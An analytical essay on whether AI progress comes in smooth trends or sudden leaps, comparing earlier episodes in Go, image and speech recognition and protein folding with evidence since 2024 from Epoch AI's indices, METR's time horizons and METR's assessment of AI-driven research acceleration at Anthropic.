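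Christiano thought that progress is mostly smooth once one counts the effort behind it and the weaker systems that came before. A giant jump would surprise him in anything that many people are steadily improving, and many people usually work on things that are worth a lot of money. He therefore expected big leaps in neglected fields, where a well-funded newcomer can find easy gains. Go was one such field, since individuals and small groups had written most of the earlier programs.

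His own estimate for Go illustrates this accounting. He took the old pace to be about 200 Elo points a year and AlphaGo Zero's lead over the best program of 2012 to be about 3,200 points. That is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for extra hardware and some more for games between related programs, which exaggerate rating differences. During the conversation he nevertheless raised his estimate from five or six years to about ten. He conceded that this was a large leap but expected such leaps to become rare as the money at stake grows.

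Yudkowsky thought that trend lines miss the jumps that matter. His best argument was that the lines don't measure the abilities people care about. A language model's average error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as the model grows, but nobody could tell from that line which abilities would appear at which size. He also suspected that, in hindsight, people can usually find a measure by which a leap looks smooth.

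He added that a small change in a cause can produce a huge change in the result. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001 times the size, the reaction grows about as much. The two reactors are nearly identical, and a trend in reactor design would not have shown the difference.

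Yudkowsky and Christiano came close to a direct test of their views that November, over EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky thought it might flatly refute Christiano's view. Both agreed that the right measure was the amount of play needed, and one rough estimate put the improvement at fourfold. Christiano replied that the previous two years had probably brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, that few people had worked on the problem, and that combining two published methods would already have beaten the record. If the fourfold gain took a year, it was roughly two to three times as fast as the trend Dorner measured on Atari. Both men could reconcile a burst of that size with their views.

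The eight episodes give Christiano's account some support. In speech and face recognition, where established companies competed, deep learning put the record between about four years behind the older trend and one year ahead of it. AlexNet, in a contest only two years old, was between one and six years ahead. Go and protein prediction had been small fields before DeepMind arrived, and the leaps there equaled roughly eight to ten years of progress. The leaps were larger where less money had been spent, as Christiano would expect. But the five figures were calculated in different ways, and the one for proteins rests on a single expert's expectations. Sood and colleagues offer partial support from older technologies. They found that as more technologies competed in a market, each improved in smaller but less frequent steps.

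AlphaFold 2 is Yudkowsky's best case among the eight. It combined many ideas that others could have found, yet specialists who had seen the first AlphaFold thought such accuracy was still years away. Christiano guessed that its economic value was small, which would put it among the neglected problems where his view allows leaps. That defence may be right, but it makes his view hard to test, because none of the eight episodes took place in an industry with anything like the spending he had in mind, and so they cannot show whether leaps disappear there. Yudkowsky's view is no easier to test, because he expected most of the future to be unpredictable and offered few forecasts of his own.

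*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* describes the bet that Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky eventually made on how AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved five of its six problems, just enough for a gold medal. A commenter on the bet thought this came close to a win for Yudkowsky, though it didn't yet meet the terms. The five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) therefore concluded that the medals were weak evidence about the pace of progress, even though they could surprise forecasters.

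### Signs that were visible at the time

Nobody can tell from the first fast year how long a fast phase will last. Some evidence available during these episodes did correctly suggest what would follow, but each sign is based on only a few cases.

The most useful sign of whether progress would continue was where the gain came from. BigGAN's gain in 2018 came mostly from size, but widening the network further already brought no benefit on ImageNet, and GAN progress slowed sharply after 2019. Growth in training compute also depended on spending, and Carey warned within two months of the report that the trend would soon be unaffordable. AlphaGo was the opposite case, because its rating kept climbing while the number of chips it played on fell. But dependence on size doesn't always mean that progress will soon slow. Pretrained language models also gained from size, and they were still improving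 fast years later because increasing their size kept helping and developers could still pay for it.

Wide copying probably also helps a fast phase outlast its first year, but the evidence is one clear example, one contrast and one exception. A year after AlexNet, nine teams had beaten it without outside data, and the fast pace lasted two more rounds. BigGAN is the contrast, since few laboratories could afford to train one. The exception is AlphaFold 2, which spread to nearly every group in its field, yet progress on protein complexes still seems to have stalled after one big gain.

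A second measurement after an initial advance could show whether it was a one-time jump or the start of faster progress. Results on ImageNet, Go and speech recognition were all still improving quickly in the next interval, but predictions of protein complexes were not. This test is a weak guide to progress over longer periods, because GANs were still improving quickly at several measurements in 2018 and 2019 and then stalled.

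Related tests with more room for improvement helped show when a fast phase had really ended. ImageNet's localisation and detection tasks slowed along with classification in 2016, so faulty labels were probably not the whole cause. IBM's results on four sets of telephone calls provided similar evidence for speech, but only in 2021, four years after the slowdown began.

Expert impressions were less reliable, and in two cases too cautious. AlQuraishi's 2018 warning that DeepMind's leap might be a one-off was premature. In 2015, IBM's researchers allowed a decade for machines to match people at telephone transcription, but on Switchboard it took about two years. The forecasts that compute growth would slow held up better, probably because they were based on prices and chip supply, which people could check.

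## How the speed-up claimed since 2022 differs from the earlier ones

Claims that AI progress has accelerated since 2022 usually refer to one of two speed-ups. The first began in 2024 and appears in the combined results of all the leading developers. The second began at Anthropic around October 2025. The nonprofit evaluator METR thinks most of it comes from Anthropic using its own models to do research.

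### The claims and their measures

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before, or roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. A later Epoch AI analysis separated reasoning models from the rest. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, while the best other models gained 6.

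An index like this estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every system at the same time. Epoch AI gives the formula for a similar index that it built from mathematics tests:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. If a is 1 and b is 0, a system with ability 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly, one with ability 1 has 73%, and one with ability 2 has 88%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, much as 120 extra Elo points double the odds of winning a game.

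METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR needed this scale because no existing test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. METR therefore combined tasks that take people a few seconds with others that take up to eight hours. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon now grows about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, so it doubles about twice as often. Epoch AI estimated a smaller speed-up of 40% in the same measure from October 2024.

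In April 2026, Epoch AI compared candidate curves and found a speed-up in the composite index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. It found none on WeirdML, which tests models on writing machine-learning programs for unusual data. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well as the best one, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

The claim about Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data. They mainly used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central result that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's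 overall estimate of the speed-up was "around twice", for well-specified tasks only, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that pooling the models of all developers gave 1.4, which makes the estimate of about 2 look less firm.

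| Measure | Whose systems | Break | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, best score | All developers | April 2024 | about 8 points a year | about 15 points a year |
| Epoch index, by kind of model | All developers | September 2024 | 6 points a year (other models) | 14 points a year (reasoning models) |
| METR's time horizon | All developers | 2024 | 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
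| Anthropic's index | Anthropic | October 2025 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's index, pooled | All developers | October 2025 | 1 | 1.4 |

METR's baseline for its overall judgement runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it already includes most of the first speed-up.

### How much of Anthropic's gain was catching up

Epoch AI's scores for released models allow a rough check on METR's figure. From February 2024 to September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 to 146.9, or 12.9 points a year. By June 2026 it had reached 162.5, a rise of 22 points a year, which is 1.7 times the earlier pace. Claude Opus 5 scored slightly lower in late July, and extending the second period to that date lowers the ratio to 1.5.

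The public scores also help explain why the pooled estimate is lower. In September 2025 Anthropic's best model was 3.1 points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 it was 0.8 points ahead of the best rival. About a quarter of Anthropic's gain over those months therefore came from overtaking other developers, which it cannot repeat while it leads. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

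In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that Anthropic's released models alone could show a single jump in scores at Mythos, its strongest model line of 2026, with an unchanged rate of progress otherwise. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Including Anthropic's unreleased models rules out that reading and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders therefore can't check the evidence that distinguishes a one-time jump from a faster rate.

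### Likenesses to the earlier episodes

As in six of the eight earlier cases, a new method preceded the speed-up. Epoch AI's best-fitting curve combines a jump when reasoning models arrived with a steeper slope afterwards. ImageNet classification also improved faster for several years after 2011, rather than in a single jump. But Epoch AI warns that within the same few months developers also began to use more computation when a model answers and to rely more on reinforcement learning, so nobody can say how much the reasoning steps alone contributed. The current fast phase was about two years old in late 2026, and most of the earlier ones lasted between two and six years.

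The first speed-up also followed a slow stretch, as the ones in speech and face recognition did. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by only 1.5 points. Before GPT-4 it had been climbing fast. These are the possible baselines for the pace of 16.6 points a year between April 2024 and November 2025, measured from one record-holder to another:

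| Baseline | First and last record | Points a year | 2024–2025 was faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2023 | GLaM (109.0) to GPT-4 (125.8) | 13.4 | 1.2 times |
| December 2021 to April 2024 | GLaM to GPT-4 Turbo (127.3) | 7.9 | 2.1 times |
| March 2022 to April 2024 | GPT-3.5 (118.6) to GPT-4 Turbo | 4.2 | 4 times |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo | 1.4 | 12 times |

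Epoch AI's figure of about 8 points a year matches the average from December 2021 to April 2024, a period that combines a fast stretch and a nearly flat one. The acceleration was slight or very large, depending on the baseline. The early scores are very uncertain (the 90% interval for GLaM, a Google model, runs from 89 to 116), and more than half of the gain before GPT-4 came in three months. I think the safest conclusion is that progress since 2024 has been faster than the average of the previous few years, and perhaps only a little faster than its fastest earlier stretch.

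METR's finding about Anthropic may have a milder version of the same problem, as Infobae reported. On the public scores, Anthropic gained 12.9 points a year up to September 2025, somewhat less than the 14.8 gained by the industry's best models over the same months. This shortfall was milder than the lull in speech recognition, and correcting for it would reduce the 1.9 but not eliminate it.

Researchers are also running out of tests again. Second Thoughts describes benchmarks that models now master almost as soon as they appear. Epoch AI said the main limit on its analysis was the supply of tests that can span many generations of models. In the earlier episodes in face recognition, language and protein structure, researchers could no longer measure the pace of progress once the tests ran out, and the same could happen now even if the pace holds.

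### Many tasks on a scale with no top

Most of the earlier records tracked a single task. Second Thoughts notes that someone who studied speech recognition scores in 2013 could not have guessed that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. A composite index depends less on any one task, so one lucky result hardly moves it and a single saturated test doesn't end the series. This makes it more likely that the 2024 speed-up was real and that later progress will be measurable.

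The fact that the speed-up claimed since 2022 appears across many tests is only weak evidence that the faster pace will last. The same models are scored on all the tests, so if the method behind them stops improving, scores on every test will stall together. GLUE also averaged scores across nine tasks, but gains in its record score still slowed sharply within fourteen months as it neared its ceiling.

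Unlike an error rate, the Epoch index has no limit, because its makers can always add harder questions. But it still needs questions that the best systems sometimes get wrong, and its scores are less precise when there are few of them. The 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. The wider interval covers more than five months of progress at the current pace. Part of the difference comes from the scale, since o1 lies between the two models whose scores Epoch AI fixes and Fable 5 lies well above both. Either way, a change of pace will take longer to detect at the top of the index than in the middle.

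### Growing budgets

By about 2018, developers had used up most of the cheap spare computing power. Since then, growth in training compute has depended mostly on rising budgets, increasingly funded by customers. Todd finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. GANs and Go programs never earned comparable sums. This difference makes a speed-up lasting several years more likely now than it was then.

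Revenue that grew eightfold every year would be 512 times as large after three years. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Todd shows that part of the rise in the total growth rate comes from Anthropic's increasing share of revenue, which would speed up total growth even if neither company grew faster. He leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it earns most of the revenue.

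Researchers disagree about how much spending matters to the recent acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. The technology writer Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Both can be right, because training compute is only one input, and a company can also hire more people and buy more computing power for experiments. If those inputs were the main cause, the pace will fall back when their growth does.

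As in earlier episodes, developers can increase some uses of compute quickly, but only for a while. A developer that spends 1% of its compute on reinforcement learning can raise that to 10% with little effect on the rest of its budget, but another tenfold increase would take the whole budget. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the budget does. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that time horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The catch-up in training compute before 2018 was also partly temporary. The slowdown had not arrived by mid-2026, when the best scores on the Epoch index were still rising in a straight line. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, though it changed its mind about this several times during the work and said it had little confidence in the conclusion.

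### Tasks that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which a computer can supply automatically if the task has a checkable result. It can run a program against tests or compare a mathematics answer with the known solution. Developers can therefore generate almost unlimited practice, as DeepMind did by having its Go programs play themselves. A shortage of examples held back the prediction of RNA structures, but it is unlikely to stop progress in programming soon. A lasting speed-up is more likely on tasks with checkable results than it was in most of the earlier cases.

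Epoch AI points out that the three measures on which it found acceleration all concentrate on programming and mathematics, which the laboratories had deliberately targeted and which are easy to check automatically. This is a reason to doubt that AI progress in general has sped up. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But there are few earlier WeirdML scores to compare, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

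METR is similarly cautious about its own result. Anthropic's index consists of easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other tasks. It could also understate future progress if models take over more of the research.

### AI that does part of the research

None of the systems that improved in the eight earlier episodes helped design its successor. AlphaGo Zero came closest, since each version of its network guided the games that trained the next, but people designed the program, and this process could only make it better at Go. A model that writes software can speed up work on its successor. If this is already happening on a large scale, it is the strongest reason to think that the current pace will last or increase.

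METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, but calls the number very uncertain. It thinks other factors probably also contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI contributes to research mainly as an assistant, and that contributions made entirely by AI are still rare, though there are signs that they will soon matter more.

The public evidence about the size of the effect is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't translate directly into a faster company. METR (2026) had already criticised this kind of evidence in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk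 report. It judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion and that its survey of model users revealed little, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but said this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from the eightfold rise that, if each line was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output under every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree. His result depends mostly on the assumption about quality, which Anthropic's caveat casts doubt on.

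### Scores that outsiders can't check

Independent organisers scored the entries on ImageNet and in the face recognition tests. The evidence for acceleration at Anthropic comes from the company's own index and from scores for three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Among the earlier cases, only the AlphaGo ratings were similar, because DeepMind's programs mostly played each other, but DeepMind published the ratings and the results.

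METR's staff saw the data and say they reached their own conclusions, which makes their account much better evidence than a company's unsupported claim. But Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to read it.

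Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining what drives the speed-up would give competitors a plan for going faster and so increase the risks METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. A faster pace might please investors and alarm regulators, so the company could have had reason to make the speed-up look either larger or smaller.

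Anthropic's public statements about the speed-up erred, if anything, on the low side. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated from that version's numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

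All of this makes every estimate of the speed-up less certain, though it isn't evidence about whether the speed-up will last. A later slowdown could also go unseen if Anthropic chose not to publish the scores.

### Cotra and Naam

Two responses from November 2026 show how far apart informed readers are. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls METR's findings the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than two. Her starting point is

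effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

where the multipliers are improvements in method that get more out of the same computation. On a logarithmic scale the two add up. If methods supply a share s of normal progress and training compute grows no faster than before, then raising the overall pace by a factor g requires

speed-up in methods = 1 + (g − 1) / s

For the overall pace to double, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast as normal if they supply two thirds of normal progress, and 3 times as fast if they supply half. Cotra considers this range reasonable but uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments that need compute. If both matter equally, progress in methods rises only with the square root of the work done, so the work must speed up four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research moves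 faster, so she puts the speed-up in work now needed at about ten times. This is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported.

The calculated speed-up in researchers' work depends heavily on the figure used for the overall pace of progress. If methods supply half of normal progress, METR's low figure of 1.3 gives a speed-up of about 2.6, the pooled 1.4 gives about 3.2, and the high figure of 3 gives 25. The agreement with the staff polls is therefore weak support, since the calculation could have matched almost any poll result.

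Cotra expects the effect to compound, because better models will speed up researchers further. A naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. But by her own argument about ideas running out, the speed-up could also fade. The number of human researchers is growing at about its old rate, so AI's help has to keep increasing just to hold progress at twice its former pace. If that help levelled off, progress would gradually slow again.

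Naam thinks the benchmarks behind such forecasts are badly misleading about real work. His main evidence is OpenAI's data, published in September 2026 and updated in November, on how often its models succeed at tasks of different lengths inside the company. After adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faults in the tools, he finds that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. Google's figure is about nine minutes. Estimates derived from the Epoch index and METR's tasks are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR had expected a smaller gap, because it times its tasks on people who are new to them, and an expert could be up to ten times faster.

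How fast the time horizon on real tasks grows matters more than how far it trails the benchmarks. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points on the Epoch index double the time horizon, so at 14 points a year it should double about every four months. If the horizon on real tasks stayed 33 times shorter than on benchmarks, real work would stay nearly two years behind. But Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks predict, which would mean that the gap is widening.

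Unlike results on a fixed benchmark, OpenAI's figures depend on which tasks staff choose to give the models. Staff probably hand over harder work as they come to trust the models, so the models could be improving even though the line is nearly flat. The figures also cover only a few months at OpenAI, while METR studied Anthropic. Still, they count against the larger claims. For researchers to work ten times as fast, everything they still do themselves, including planning, checking and waiting for results, must fit into a tenth of the time their work used to take. That is hard to reconcile with models that often fail on tasks longer than 15 minutes.

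They count much less against METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled. An assistant that handles thousands of short tasks can speed up a laboratory without finishing a long one alone, and people METR interviewed describe that kind of help. Naam accepts that Anthropic has accelerated, but attributes much of it to catching up. He and Cotra differ most over whether help with short tasks will grow into the ability to run long projects. Cotra's forecast depends on that growth, and OpenAI's data do not yet show it.

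Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible and wants the company to publish the kind of data that OpenAI has. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would release its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks.
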